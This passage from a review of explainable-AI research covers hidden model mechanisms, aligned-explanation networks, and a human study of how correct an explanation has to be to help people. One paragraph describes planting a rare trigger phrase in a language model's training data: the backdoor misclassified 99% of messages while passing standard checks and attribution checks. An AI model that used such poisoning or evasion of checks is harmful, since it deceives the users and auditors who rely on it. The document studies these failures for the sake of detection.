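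The theorem mostly restates the familiar point that models with equal outputs can use different mechanisms, as the two DNA networks f and g do. It also shows that no combination of such checks, however strict, can separate the two models. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis extend it to an input that is almost always close to zero instead of exactly zero. When they gave v a standard deviation of up to 0.1, the test results differed only slightly, while the fidelity gap stayed near 0.4. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but it does not estimate how often accurate models have this kind of fault.

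Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that testers need access to the inside of a model to detect such a failure, so a closed model behind a vendor's interface can't be certified against it without an inspection. This holds only if testers can't choose the inputs. Someone who submits the same photograph twice, with the infrared channel off and then on, gets two different scores from f′ without seeing its gradients. This is the ordinary test of whether a model relies on a feature, and it has the usual difficulty that the tester must know what to change.

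Many explanation methods would also miss the difference between f and f′. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives v no credit in any test photograph, because v always equals the baseline there, so the two models get identical maps. The same study's language-model experiment confirms that this can happen. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely, and planted a rare phrase in some of the training messages from one class. When 20% of that class's training messages contained the phrase, adding it to other messages made the model misclassify 99% of them. Planting the phrase hardly changed the results of standard checks on clean messages or the integrated-gradients profile.

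The explanation check did respond to a similar attack on a simpler linear classifier. As the attack became more effective, the distance between the classifier's attribution profile and the reference rose from 0.10 to 0.18. But elsewhere the study sets the limit for an acceptable explanation at 0.20, so the classifier would have passed even when the attack worked on 88% of messages.

### Explanations built into the network

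Accuracy also fails to guarantee a useful map when the map is part of the calculation. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, call an explanation aligned if it directly produces the prediction, and argue that alignment depends on a network's architecture. Their networks, called PiNets, calculate a coefficient for each pixel and then add up the results:

prediction = constant + sum of (coefficient × pixel value).

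The coefficients serve as the attribution map. One version of the network, which computed the coefficients in a very simple stage, classified artificial pictures of shapes accurately, but its maps located the shapes hardly better than chance. This is possible because different coefficients can produce the same prediction, as 0, 0, 3, 0 and 3, 0, 0, 0 do when four pixels all have the value 1. Training for accuracy doesn't reward the network for putting the 3 where the shape is.

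Versions whose final layers preserve the picture's spatial layout located the shapes much better, even without being given their locations. Lobet and Chiaromonte conclude that accuracy and meaningful explanations are "not automatically coupled" in such networks. Their conclusion allows that training for accuracy can sometimes produce good explanations, as it did in these better versions.

An aligned map can still leave out something the network relies on, because each coefficient may depend on the whole picture. In Lobet and Chiaromonte's example of a cat next to a litter box, the network could put large coefficients on the cat only when it detects the box. The map would highlight the cat, but removing the box would change the prediction. They treat this as a separate problem, which they call a lack of robustness.

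### How people use imperfect explanations

Even a faithful explanation of an accurate model may not help the person reading it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people recruited online. They saw artificial time series and had to predict whether an AI would label each one A or B. Each series was a randomly wandering line with a peak added for class A or a valley for class B. A highlighted region showed where to look but not which class was correct. Participants practised on 20 series with feedback, then took a test on 20 more without it.

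The researchers shifted the highlighted region so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the peak or valley, and showed each person only one of these levels:

| Overlap with the decisive region | Average share of correct predictions | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | not stated |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50%. The drops from 100% overlap to 70% and to 55% were statistically significant, but the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Lowering the overlap from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because most people at 70% were already close to guessing. For a region of this length, a 70% overlap is an IoU of 21/39, or 0.54, which would be a respectable agreement score in many benchmarks.

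Even when the highlighting fully overlapped with the decisive features, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could correctly describe the rule afterwards. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75% right.

The study measured whether people understood the AI, not whether they trusted it or would have relied on its decisions. But its results suggest that feeling you understand an AI is a poor reason to trust it. More than a third of the people shown the worst explanations said they understood the AI, although their group predicted its answers barely better than chance. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with how well they predicted the answers only when the highlighting was fully correct, and even then the correlation was weak to moderate.

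The study also can't show whether explanations of inaccurate models deserve less trust, because the simulated AI was always right. Correct highlighting therefore showed both what the AI used and what decided the true answer. Baer and colleagues propose varying the two separately in a future study. For example, an AI could follow a flawed rule while the highlighting accurately showed the part of the series that the rule used, and participants would have to notice that it was the wrong part.
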